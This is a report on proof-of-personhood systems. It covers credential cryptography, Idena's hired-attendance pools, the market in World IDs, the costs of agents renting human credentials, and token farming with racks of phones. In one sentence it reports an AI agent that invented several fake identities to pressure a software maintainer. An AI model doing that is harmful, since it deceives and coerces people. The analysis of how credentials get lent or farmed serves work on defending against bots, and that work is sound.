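An issuer, such as a government or a non-profit, must give each eligible person at most one credential and limit the damage if someone sells or steals it. The credential must also give its holder a different pseudonym at each service and prevent the issuer and the services from connecting these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. Adler and colleagues call this unlinkable pseudonymity.

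The one-per-person limit is meant to prevent Sybil attacks. Without unlinkability, the credential would work like a national ID number that every website could use to track its holder.

Adler and colleagues prefer personhood credentials to CAPTCHAs because puzzles that people solve better than software are becoming scarce. They judged that AI systems could not pass as people offline or forge strong cryptography, and the credentials depend on both limits. They made the judgement about cryptography in 2024, based on mathematical problems that nobody then knew how to solve efficiently. A working system would therefore need a way to replace its cryptography if someone found an efficient solution.

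Ordinary identity checks reveal who a visitor is when the site only needs to know that the visitor is a person. The site then holds sensitive documents that thieves may want. The checks are also becoming easier to fool, because AI tools can fake a photograph of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. With a personhood credential, people show their documents once, to an issuer they choose, and websites never see the documents.

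### From enrolment to a pseudonym

Suppose Maya wants to join an online forum that accepts credentials from her government. One design that Adler and colleagues sketch would work like this:

1. **Enrolment.** Maya gives the issuer evidence that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. The evidence could be an identity document, a biometric such as an iris scan, or the word of people already in the system. Tobin South, one of the proposal's authors, told MIT's *3 Questions* that people would have to show up in person or have an existing relationship with the government, such as a tax number.
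2. **Issuance.** Maya's phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys and marks her document as used.
3. **Proof.** When Maya signs up at the forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one.
4. **Pseudonym.** The phone also calculates a number from the private key and the forum's name. Cryptographers call this number a nullifier. The forum stores it as Maya's pseudonym.

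The issuer can record that it has accepted Maya's document without recording which key it gave her. It also has to avoid keeping indirect clues, since a log of when it added each key could reveal which one is hers.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Garg and Montgomery, in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph*, give the formal definition. Both sides know a public statement x. The prover also knows a secret w for which an agreed check gives C(x, w) = 1. The proof system must have three properties:

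- **Completeness.** A prover who has a valid secret convinces an honest verifier almost every time.
- **Soundness.** If no valid secret exists, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of success.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the secret, so the exchange cannot have revealed anything about it.

In Maya's case, x is the issuer's list, the forum's name and her pseudonym, and w is her private key. The check gives 1 only if the key matches an entry on the list and produces that pseudonym. If the proof did not cover the pseudonym, Maya could make up a new one on each visit.

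The pseudonym is

pseudonym = F(private key, service name),

where F always gives the same result for the same inputs but is infeasible to reverse. The forum sees the same number whenever Maya returns. A ticket site sees a different number, and the two sites cannot tell that both came from one key.

If Maya posts scams, the forum can block her pseudonym. If she comes back with a new e-mail address, phone number and browser, her key will still produce the same pseudonym, so the forum will refuse her. The forum does this without learning her name, and the ticket site doesn't find out about the ban.

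Maya could still return with a new key by reporting her phone lost. The issuer would have to give her a replacement credential, and a new private key would produce a new pseudonym at every service. The same could happen whenever a credential expires. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement weakens the limit, while difficult replacement could lock honest people out of important services. The new credential could reuse the old secret, but only if a copy survives somewhere other than the lost phone.

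### How several issuers raise the cap

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person can hold credentials from several. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, expresses the resulting cap as a formula. If issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities on a site in a given period, and the site accepts several issuers, one person can appear as at most

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

different visitors. Suppose a forum allows one account per credential, and an abuser wants 10,000 accounts.

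| Issuers the forum accepts | Most accounts per person | Fewest people for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 1 | 10,000 |
| Three governments, each enrolling only its own residents | 1 | 10,000 |
| A government, a non-profit and a company, all open to the same people | 3 | 3,334 |
| Ten issuers, all open to the same people | 10 | 1,000 |

Extra issuers also weaken bans. In the third row, a person banned from the forum can return twice with their other two credentials. The price of renting an identity may fall too, because a person with two spare credentials loses less by lending one.

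Adler and colleagues argue for allowing each person a small number of credentials, enough to give people a choice of issuer but too few for large-scale deception. They consider a single issuer dangerous because anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential, and because an issuer with no rival could set its own terms. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could check privately whether another issuer has already accepted it. That would restore the one-per-person limit, but it would involve people with an issuer they may have deliberately avoided.

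Porcelli's formula holds only if all accepted issuers are honest and each person enrols only once with each. The enrolment condition is hard to meet in the European Union, for example, where member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet will contain identity data unique to each person within a member state. In Porcelli's design, an issuer checks the wallet and gives the browser a fixed number of anonymous tokens, and the browser uses one to open a session on a website. The issuer recognises returning users by a wallet-generated pseudonym. But the current wallet design lets users hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and delete them, so one person can enrol repeatedly and collect new tokens each time.

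Those tokens also carry no lasting pseudonym, so a site can end an abusive session but cannot refuse the same person when they return with another token. Porcelli's ideal version would add a pseudonym for each site and time period, so a ban could last until that period ended.

### The 2026 cryptographic framework

Adler and colleagues set out requirements and left the choice of cryptography open. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns similar aims into formal definitions and gives constructions that meet them. The framework has two types of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that the holder is unique and can include basic facts such as age. People issue each other verifiable relationship credentials, which record reputation and real-world dealings.

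LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that combined personhood credentials with relationship credentials. Two open-source programmers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and sign relationship credentials for each other. When Alice later applies for contributor access to a software project, she shows her personhood credential and Bob's statement that she is a contributor.

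The framework defines security using ideal functionalities. An ideal functionality is an imaginary, perfectly honest party that admits each person once and tells each service only what it is entitled to know. A real system is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against this imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues apply this method to Sybil-resistance, unlinkability across contexts, and authenticated personhood, which requires that a proof come from someone an authority has certified.

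Relationship credentials allow more detailed proofs. In one of Garg and Montgomery's examples, a researcher proves that at least four people with valid credentials have endorsed her as a cryptographer, without revealing who they are. In another, a Linux developer proves that two chains of acquaintances, each at most five links long, connect him to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The proof hides the chains because an attacker could use them to work out whom to deceive. According to Garg and Montgomery, traditional anonymous credentials cannot support either proof.

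Linux is the intended test case. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* traces the project to the XZ attack, in which someone using a fictitious identity spent two years gaining control of a popular Linux program. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) presented the system to kernel developers in October as ready to adopt. The system could also have hindered the Claude Mythos 5 agent that invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer, because each identity would have needed its own credential.

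The one-per-person limit depends on the issuers. If an authority enrols one person twice, both credentials produce valid proofs. In the blockchain company Parity's system, the cryptography proves that a key belongs to a set, and a separate process has to make sure that the set contains distinct people. The choice of issuer matters more if many organisations can issue credentials. LF Decentralized Trust lists companies, universities and communities as possible issuers, and a person may belong to dozens of those. A service that accepted credentials from all of them would have a very high limit per person.

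The mathematics cannot prevent people from lending their credentials either, because completeness means that a valid key convinces the verifier no matter who uses it. Parity therefore lists the abuse of valid credentials among the problems that applications must solve themselves.

Relationship credentials might make it more expensive to borrow someone's credential. A well-connected developer could still lend a credential and its endorsements, but a stranger hired for a few dollars would have no endorsements to offer. How much this helps depends on what counts as an endorsement. LF Decentralized Trust describes a 2026 event where 200 people used an app to exchange relationship credentials and made more than 650 connections in a day, an average of at least six each. If a service treated each of these connections as an endorsement, endorsements would be easy to get.

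### Lending a credential to an agent

The main objection to personhood credentials is that a willing person can let an agent use theirs without forging anything or deceiving the issuer. The holder could give the agent the private key, keep the key and produce proofs on request, or open an account and hand over the password.

Adler and colleagues accept that some people will let AI systems use their credentials. They give the example of a man who lets an AI system run a romance scam from his one verified dating profile, and argue that he can do much less harm with one profile than with hundreds. If a service let people use their credentials without limit, they would expect "authentication farms" to appear, in which people verify accounts all day and pass them to bots, much as workers in CAPTCHA farms solve puzzles. With a limit, each worker would soon run out of accounts to sell.

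They also expect the limit to raise the price, since fewer credentials will be for sale and people will be reluctant to part with their only one. That argument is convincing when someone sells the credential outright, but weaker when someone lends it for use at a single service. Suppose 1,000 services accept Maya's credential and she uses 20 of them (invented figures). She can lend it for use at any of the other 980 without giving up anything she wants. If that service bans her pseudonym, her own accounts are safe, because unlinkability stops the other services from finding out. The privacy requirement therefore lowers the risk of lending, which lets lenders accept a lower price.

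Even a low price would deter some bulk buyers. At $5 each, the most that RentAHuman posters offered for registering at a cryptocurrency exchange, 10,000 accounts would cost $50,000, compared with $2,600 for the same number of US phone codes. But an agent that needs one account would pay only $5, and people have already rented out their places in existing personhood systems.

Porcelli treats the "renter" as one of seven adversaries and reaches a similar conclusion. His system cannot distinguish a rented token from one that a person has given to their own assistant, and can only limit how many tokens each person has.

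Designers have proposed several further defences. Their likely effect depends on how the holder lends the credential.

| Defence | Holder sells the key | Holder produces proofs on request | Holder hands over an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer re-authenticates the holder | Works until the next check, unless the seller helps again | No effect | No effect unless the service repeats the check |
| Credential expires | Works until expiry, unless the seller renews it | No effect until renewal | No effect unless the service asks for a new proof |
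| Key locked in a device | Buyer needs the device | No effect | No effect |
| Owner revealed after overuse | Risky if the buyer exceeds the limit | Holder can stay within the limit | No effect |
| Buyer can steal the seller's secret | Seller has already given it away | Seller risks losing it | No effect |

Re-authentication means checking that the person using a credential is the one who received it. If the lender charges f for each check, and the service repeats the check every T days, using an account for D days costs an extra

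f × D / T.

Assuming a fee of $1 per check, an account would cost about $12 a year with monthly checks and $365 with daily ones. Honest users would have to complete just as many checks.

Those checks can also expose biometric data. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft re-authentication design for World ID, a personhood system based on iris scans. Face-matching software in a sealed part of a cloud server processes the raw biometric data and signs the result. The user's device then proves to the website that the result belongs to the right credential and that it responds to the website's current request. The website does not need the face image, but the user must trust the cloud server and its closed software. A separate World ID method compares faces on the user's phone, which keeps the image out of the cloud but requires trust in the phone.

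Some people might accept such checks. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025) reports on online interviews with 23 people, whose suggestions included periodic biometric checks and credentials that expire. The sample is too small to show how most users would react.

Adler and colleagues think short expiry dates may be easier for some issuers, because re-authenticating people without reducing their privacy is difficult. Someone who buys a credential would then have to return to the seller for each renewal. An expiry date also reduces the harm from a lost credential. But if renewal requires an office visit or a valid document, people who live far away or whose papers have lapsed may lose access. More frequent renewals also give the issuer more records of when each person was active.

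Hardware binding stores the private key in a device that will not release it. When the EU wallet presents a document, it already proves that the device holds the key. Hardware binding prevents a seller from sending copies of the key to many buyers, but not the owner from approving requests on an agent's behalf or leaving an old phone in a rack like those in SIM farms. It also burdens people who don't own a suitable device, and people who lose one and have to wait for a replacement.

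Penalties aim to make the lender afraid of the buyer or of exposure. Porcelli discusses tokens that reveal their owner after more than N uses at one site. A straight line illustrates the idea for N = 1. Let s be a number that identifies the owner and r a random number. At each use, the site chooses a value x and the holder returns

y = s + r × x.

One answer reveals nothing about s, because every possible s fits some value of r, but two answers are enough to calculate it. If the site sends 2 and gets 13, then sends 5 and gets 22, r = (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3 and s = 13 − 6 = 7. A lender who keeps everyone within the limit stays anonymous, so people lose their anonymity for overuse, not for lending. A thief or a software fault could expose an honest person.

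Another proposal that Porcelli discusses would let a buyer steal the seller's secret during the transaction, so the seller would have to trust the buyer. The same design could also endanger people who let a carer or a legitimate assistant use their credential. Neither kind of token has been built.

Legal penalties conflict with the anonymity that the credential is meant to protect. Adler and colleagues point out that a victim must identify the person behind an agent to sue them, which a personhood credential alone does not allow. A service can suspend the credential on its own site, but it cannot tell a court whose credential it was.

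### Exclusion and the power of issuers

Many people would have trouble getting a credential. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may be unable to obtain or keep a credential based on government papers. Porcelli's EU design would exclude anyone without an EU identity in a wallet, including residents of other countries.

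Adler and colleagues reply that different issuers can serve different people. Someone without a passport might enrol with an iris scan or through people who know them. But biometric systems may be less accurate for some groups, and a person with separate social circles could get a credential through each circle. A service that accepts credentials from all these issuers will include more people, but anyone who qualifies with several issuers can hold several credentials.

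Issuers would also gain power over their users. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and readers might dismiss their writing because it came from unverified accounts. In Porcelli's design, a state can stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, although the tokens they already hold work until the current period ends. He concludes that even his ideal version would leave the state with this power.

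An issuer could also abuse its position by creating credentials for people who don't exist. A public list of keys would reveal this only if the number of keys were implausibly high. If an issuer with 50 million real users added 1% more keys (invented figures), it would control 500,000 fake credentials, all of which would produce valid proofs.

Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, published source code, minimal data collection and competition between issuers. They also suggest a governing body modelled on ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Audits could catch an issuer that cheats in secret, but they would do little against a government that openly changes the rules. Competition helps only if the services people need accept credentials from more than one issuer.

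Commercial interests also complicate the choice of issuer. Adler and colleagues note that some existing personhood systems have their own cryptocurrencies, which could give issuers a financial stake in their users. The researchers disclose that three of them were at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led World ID's early development. They say the paper does not endorse World ID or any other system.

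Services would gain power too, because a ban would be much harder to escape. That would help against scammers but be harsh on people who broke a rule by accident or were misjudged by a moderator. Adler and colleagues respond that services should make their rules easy to find and understand. Clear rules would not help someone banned by mistake, who would need a way to appeal.

To limit exclusion, the researchers suggest making credentials optional and using them for extra features instead of basic access. For example, a social network could label verified accounts or let users hide unverified ones. People without credentials could still join the network, but so could agents.

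## Rented and sold identities on Idena and World ID

Adler and colleagues expected people to be reluctant to part with their only personhood credential. Idena and World ID, which both try to give each person a single identity, have run long enough to test that expectation. Idena verifies people with puzzles that all members solve at the same time, and World ID uses iris scans. In both systems, some people have accepted money to let others use their identities.

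### Idena's simultaneous puzzles

An anonymous group of engineers launched the Idena blockchain in August 2019. Most blockchains give more influence to people who own more computing power or more of the currency. Idena's founders wanted each person to have one vote and an equal reward, so they had to stop anyone from joining twice.

A new Idena member needs an invitation and then attends an online "validation ceremony". Ceremonies take place every one to three weeks, at the same moment worldwide, and each member has two minutes to solve six puzzles called FLIPs. A FLIP, which members make from a pair of random words, shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story. In an example from *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025), someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Members become "verified"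 after two ceremonies and "human" after four, and must keep attending to keep their status.

One person can solve a thousand CAPTCHAs in a row but can't take a thousand two-minute tests at once. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the time limit prevents a single entity from solving more than one set of puzzles. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people can solve the puzzles for two accounts and, very rarely, three.

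Members earn Idena's currency, half for ceremonies and half for running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Between January 2020 and May 2022, the median reward per account was $14 a round, but it ranged from $1.60 to $98 as the currency's price moved. Taking part required 15 to 30 minutes.

Idena also tried to prevent members from selling their accounts. It locks 20% of every reward as a stake, which the holder of the account's private key can withdraw only by destroying the identity. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore sell the account, then destroy it and withdraw the stake. The buyer would also have to pass the ceremonies, because an account that repeatedly misses or fails them loses its status and its stake. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that these rules suppressed account sales.

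### How researchers traced the paymasters

The rules did not stop anyone from hiring people to attend. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) had warned that designs like Idena's seem to assume a lone attacker with only one body. In a model on bford.info, Ford describes an attacker who hires helpers, pays them from their accounts' income, and doubles the number of accounts each round.

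By 2020, some Idena accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, and the money then went to cryptocurrency exchanges. Modified versions of Idena's software hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to attend ceremonies.

Ohlhaver and colleagues set out to measure how common this was. Two of them have a stake in Idena, since Nikulin is a founder and both he and Berman own some of its currency. Measuring became easier after March 2021, when Idena let members join public pools, each run by one operator. They examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator held the members' private keys. For example, many accounts in a pool might make the same transaction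 at once, or send the operator rewards they had earned before joining.

All 31 pools showed signs of this, though less clearly in two. The researchers then followed payments between pools and counted linked pools as one entity, which left 23 entities. The table shows their position in May 2022, and its rows overlap.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 23 entities behind the 31 pools | About 40% | About 48% |
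| Three largest entities | About 19% | About 24% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| Members outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

The evidence that operators held the keys is strong because it comes from a public ledger, but the ledger does not show what the members knew or had agreed to. Ohlhaver and colleagues call the members "puppets" who did not understand what they were giving up. They infer this partly from finding no advertising for key-holding services, no lawsuits and no member complaints about operators. But some members may have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid running a node.

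Operators in Russia and Indonesia, who controlled about 14% of all accounts, openly said they paid people to attend. That share is well established, and 40% is a reasonable estimate of the total. The total could be higher because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools, which held 21.5% of the accounts.

### What the participants earned

Nobody has measured what the operators paid. The researchers know only what each account earned, roughly $2 to $14 a round as the pools grew, and the median hourly wage, which they put at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. If operators paid those wages for half an hour's work, each person would have received $0.36 or $1.09 a round. The operator would then have kept $1.64 or $0.91 of a $2 reward, and $13.64 or $12.91 of a $14 reward.

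Some participants may have received nothing. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had paid them.

### How Idena's changes fared

In December 2020, Idena began displaying its web address across the screen during puzzles, hoping that hired participants would find out what they were part of. Few did, and the pools kept growing. Participants might not have understood or cared about the message, and an operator could replace anyone who left.

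The public pools of March 2021 were a compromise. An operator could now run one node for a whole pool without needing the members' keys, but the pool had only one vote. This exposed the pools and also made them more profitable. Suppose each account earns c from ceremonies and m from mining, the reward for running a node. It costs t for the participant's time and n for the node. Before the change, a pool of a accounts made a profit of

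a × (c + m − t − n),

and afterwards it made

a × (c + m − t) − n.

A pool of 500 accounts therefore saved the cost of 499 nodes. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while independent members fell from 62% to 27%.

The voting rule eventually helped the independent members. In May 2022 they still had about 89% of the votes, compared with 2.4% for the larger pools. They used them to introduce "sublinear identity staking", under which rewards grow with an account's stake, but less than proportionally. A hired person's new account, with little stake, would then earn less than an established one.

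The three largest networks later shrank, and the Indonesian one, which had grown to more than 1,400 accounts, closed after further rule changes. The currency's price had also been falling, so the new rules may not be the only reason. With the change, Idena also gave up its original aim of rewarding each person equally.

### How World ID enrols people

World ID, which launched in 2023 under the name Worldcoin, checks a person's body instead of their attendance. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* describes how a new user downloads an app and visits an Orb, a metal sphere that scans their irises and checks that they belong to a living human. The system turns the iris pattern into a numerical code and compares it with those of people already enrolled. If it finds no match, the user receives a World ID on their phone. In *Prevent Double Human*, signumgc reports enrolling in 2026 without giving a name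 or showing a document.

The comparison becomes more demanding as the system grows. Let f be the chance that the codes of two different people match by mistake. If N people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is about

N × f,

as long as the result is small. With 18 million people enrolled, keeping this chance below 1% requires a mistaken match in fewer than one in 1.8 billion comparisons. The company could demand a closer match before rejecting anyone, but more people would then manage to enrol twice.

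In late October 2026, Porcelli cited World's own count of about 18 million verified people. The count was 10 million in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*, and 17.9 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million of the people counted in April 2026 were in North America. Some published totals are much higher because they include people who have the app but have never visited an Orb. In April 2025, Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that the company had issued 26.1 million IDs but verified only 12.35 million people.

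### A market in World IDs

World ID's Orb scans a person's iris once, but whoever controls the app afterwards can use the ID. The app's private key has no connection to the iris, so an ID can be transferred without another scan unless a service requires one.

People were trading World IDs by May 2023. The company behind World ID had no Orbs in mainland China, but sellers there were offering verified accounts from Cambodia, Kenya and other countries. Gizmodo reported prices as low as $30, while No BS Bitcoin's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China* quotes a price of $20. Some reports said the sellers were offering iris scans, but the company replied that the trade was in World IDs. In a statement reproduced by cryptonewz (2023), it said people had received incentives to sign up for an ID that then went to someone else's app.

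The company had detected several hundred such cases, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. About 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so the detected cases amounted to less than 0.06% of sign-ups, not counting any sales the company missed.

The asking price may have fallen sharply since then. In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of accounts advertised as verified for as little as $0.50, about 98% below the $30 reported in 2023, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The screenshot does not show that anyone paid, that the accounts worked or that their owners had visited an Orb.

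The company probably made IDs cheaper to buy by giving new users cryptocurrency, which attracted people who needed money and had little other use for World ID. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell the ID and the currency for cash. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) reports that Orb operators in several regions were reprimanded for trying to fake scans, stealing users' tokens and, in rare cases, trying to scan people against their will.

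### Making a sold ID less useful

The company planned to let users return to an Orb for a replacement ID, which would cancel the old one. This would discourage buyers, because a seller could take the ID back after being paid. It would work much like Idena's stake, but only where the seller can still reach an Orb.

World ID can also ask for a face check when someone uses the ID. The company acknowledges in its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, that a check on the user's phone offers no absolute assurance, because the user might have altered the software or the camera's input. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that combine its credentials with liveness checks. A liveness check alone won't catch someone who bought an ID, because the buyer is also a living person. To catch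 the buyer, the system has to compare their face with that of the person who enrolled.

Even a perfect face comparison would not stop the enrolled person from showing their own face for a fee. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect this kind of hired attendance to replace account sales. On Idena, it spread while the rules against selling accounts were working. They see a visible trade in World IDs as a sign of weak protection, and warn that hired attendance may follow once the company suppresses that trade.

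People also have more reasons to want a World ID than they did in 2023, when its main benefit was free cryptocurrency. In April 2026, the dating app Tinder expanded its use of World ID to the United States, and World announced a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people. A reseller who expects to make $50 on a seat could pay $30 for an identity and still profit from a single ticket. The reseller could then use the same identity for the next concert, unless the seller had taken it back.

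### What regulators ordered

Regulators have objected both to paying people for iris scans and to keeping the data. In January 2025, Brazil's data-protection authority told the company behind World ID to stop offering payment for scans, saying that money could interfere with free consent. Such a ban also removes one reason for people to enrol on behalf of someone else who will use the ID, though it can't stop that person from paying them.

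*Are We There Yet?* (2025) notes that Kenya suspended the project in 2023 while it investigated, and that Spain banned the scans. DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots* reports that in November 2025 Thai authorities ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend all operations in the country.

Orders to delete data can conflict with the limit of one ID per person. If the system no longer holds any form of someone's iris code, it cannot recognise that person when they enrol again. The Thai records are equivalent to about 7% of World's verified users. The suspension would also leave people in Thailand without a local Orb where they could cancel an ID they had sold.

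### Duplicates and hired people

Idena and World ID both seem to have been better at stopping one person from enrolling twice than at stopping real people from acting for someone else. The evidence for both points is stronger for Idena.

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bot succeeded in creating fake Idena accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. The operators' behaviour supports this, since anyone who could create 500 identities with software would have had little reason to recruit 500 people. The estimate of two or three accounts each for unusually quick members is much weaker because it comes from anecdotes.

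Idena's protection against software may not have lasted. Plesner and colleagues tested AI models on early Idena puzzles. The best single model got 77.9% right and fifteen models together got 85.2%, while people got 95.3%. Idena requires 75% for verified status and 92% for human status, so the best single model passed the lower threshold. The models tested included GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer ones would probably do better. Holding ceremonies at a fixed hour would then offer little protection, because copies of a program can attend a thousand at once. Idena added noise to its pictures in August 2022 to make them harder for software to recognise.

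World ID's success at keeping out duplicates is harder to judge because the company's totals don't show how many people enrolled twice. The 2023 trade is some indirect evidence that it does keep them out. Buyers were paying for IDs that real people had obtained, which suggests that faking an enrolment cost more than $20 to $30 or was too difficult. The $0.50 advertisement, if genuine, weakens that argument.

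The evidence that people acted for others is strongest on Idena, where public records and the operators' statements agree. The company behind World ID has confirmed that this happened there too, but nobody outside the company has measured how often.

### What distinct identities would cost

An AI agent's operator could buy an identity once or pay its owner for continued help. The table uses two reported asking prices for a World ID, $0.50 from 2026 and $30 from 2023. The Idena figures are based on an assumed payment of $2 per ceremony, with a ceremony every two weeks. In 2022, an informed member who let someone else collect the reward would have given up at least about $2 each time.

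| Distinct identities | World ID at $0.50 | World ID at $30 | Idena identity for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $30 | $52 |
| 100 | $50 | $3,000 | $5,200 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $300,000 | $520,000 |

At $30 each, distinct identities cost more than a hundred times as much as US phone codes. An abuser who makes $0.50 from each account would lose heavily at that price and break even at $0.50 per identity. An agent that needs only one identity would pay about what GPT-4 spent on its TaskRabbit worker.

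The Idena figures don't include the rewards that each account earned. An operator who paid $1.09 a round and collected $2 made a profit of 91 cents, so Idena was in effect paying operators to recruit people. World's gifts of cryptocurrency could have the same effect on a smaller scale if the buyer of an identity also received the tokens.

A World ID can also be cheaper per account than the table shows because, like a rented phone number, it works at many services. One $30 purchase could open accounts at 50 services for 60 cents each, but someone who wants 10,000 votes in one poll still needs 10,000 people.

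Buying in bulk may also raise the price, because a large buyer eventually has to persuade people who want more money. Suppose the first seller accepts $1 and each further seller wants one cent more than the last (invented figures). If the buyer pays each seller's own price, n identities cost

n × $1 + $0.01 × n × (n − 1) / 2.

A hundred identities would cost $149.50, while 10,000 would cost $509,950. The average price would rise from about $1.50 to $51.

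How fast the real price rises probably depends on the size of the system and how poor its members are. Ten thousand identities would have been 63% of Idena's accounts at its peak of 15,778, but less than 0.06% of World's verified users. The Indonesian operator recruited more than 1,400 people, apparently without running out of willing workers. Without figures for what those people received, we can't tell whether the last thousand cost more than the first hundred.

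## Attestation of devices and of agents

Websites can also use attestation instead of checking whether a visitor is human. An attestation is a signed statement by a trusted party that a device, person or agent has some property. For example, a phone maker can vouch that a visitor is using a genuine phone, or an AI company can sign the requests its agents send. Either method could admit an authorised assistant that a CAPTCHA would block.

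### Tokens that hide who earned them

Most proposals for vouching for devices build on Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018. According to Mozilla's *PACT* (2026), it was originally meant to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses, from repeatedly solving Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A visitor solves one CAPTCHA, receives several tokens, and uses one at each later site instead of solving another. Even if the CAPTCHA provider and the sites pool their records, they can't tell which visitor received which token.

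One way to achieve this is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, counting only the remainder after division by N. The visitor's browser picks a token m and a random number r, then sends

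m × rᵉ.

The issuer raises this to the power d and returns

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r.

The browser divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token. Any site can check the signature by raising it to the power e and seeing whether the result is m.

As a small example, let N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The browser calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷, which leaves 28, and the browser divides that by r to get 14. The site checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the site has seen only 5 and 14. A suitable r would connect the issuer's numbers to any other token equally well, so comparing records doesn't show which token the issuer signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

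### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple added a version of this system to its devices in 2022, replacing the CAPTCHA with a check of the device. Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues (2021), in *Private Access Tokens*, an earlier draft by engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare, give its purpose as limiting access to a service without tracking the client. It involves four parties: the client (the visitor's device), the attester (Apple), the issuer (a company such as Cloudflare that signs tokens) and the site. On a site that sells concert tickets, it works like this:

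1. The site asks the browser for a token and names an issuer it trusts.
2. The phone creates a token, blinds it, and sends it to Apple with evidence from a built-in chip that the hardware is genuine.
3. Apple checks the device and its owner's account, and makes sure that the phone has not requested too many tokens. It then forwards the blinded token to the issuer without identifying the phone.
4. The issuer signs it, relying on Apple's check.
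5. The phone removes the blinding and gives the signed token to the site, which verifies the signature.

Apple knows the device but not which site it is visiting, and the issuer knows neither the device nor its owner. The site's operator learns only that Apple approved some device. Mozilla warns that Apple and the issuer could track people if they colluded, so this privacy depends on the two staying independent.

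A token proves that a genuine device with approved software requested it and was within its limit. It doesn't prove that anyone was holding the device. It is weak evidence of presence and no evidence of intent or accountability. The limit also applies per device rather than per person, so someone with two phones gets two allowances.

### What a rack of phones can earn

An abuser can therefore get tokens by putting real phones in a rack and having software operate them. Each phone passes because everything Apple attests about it is true. The main constraint is how many tokens each phone can get.

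Let H be the price of a phone, L the number of days it lasts, E the daily cost of electricity and k the daily limit on tokens. Each token then costs

(H/L + E) / k.

Suppose a used phone costs $100, lasts two years and draws 5 watts continuously, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (all assumed figures). The phone costs 13.7 cents a day and its electricity 1.8 cents, for a total of 15.5 cents a day. The limits in the table are also invented.

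| Tokens per phone per day | Cost per token | Phones for 10,000 tokens a day | Price of those phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.0155 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $0.00155 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $0.000155 | 10 | $1,000 |

At about 155 tokens a day, a token would cost the same as a CAPTCHA solution at $1 per thousand. A limit of ten tokens a day would make each one about fifteen times as expensive, but many honest people visit more than ten protected sites a day. The calculation leaves out labour, user accounts and phones that Apple stops approving, so the true cost would be higher.

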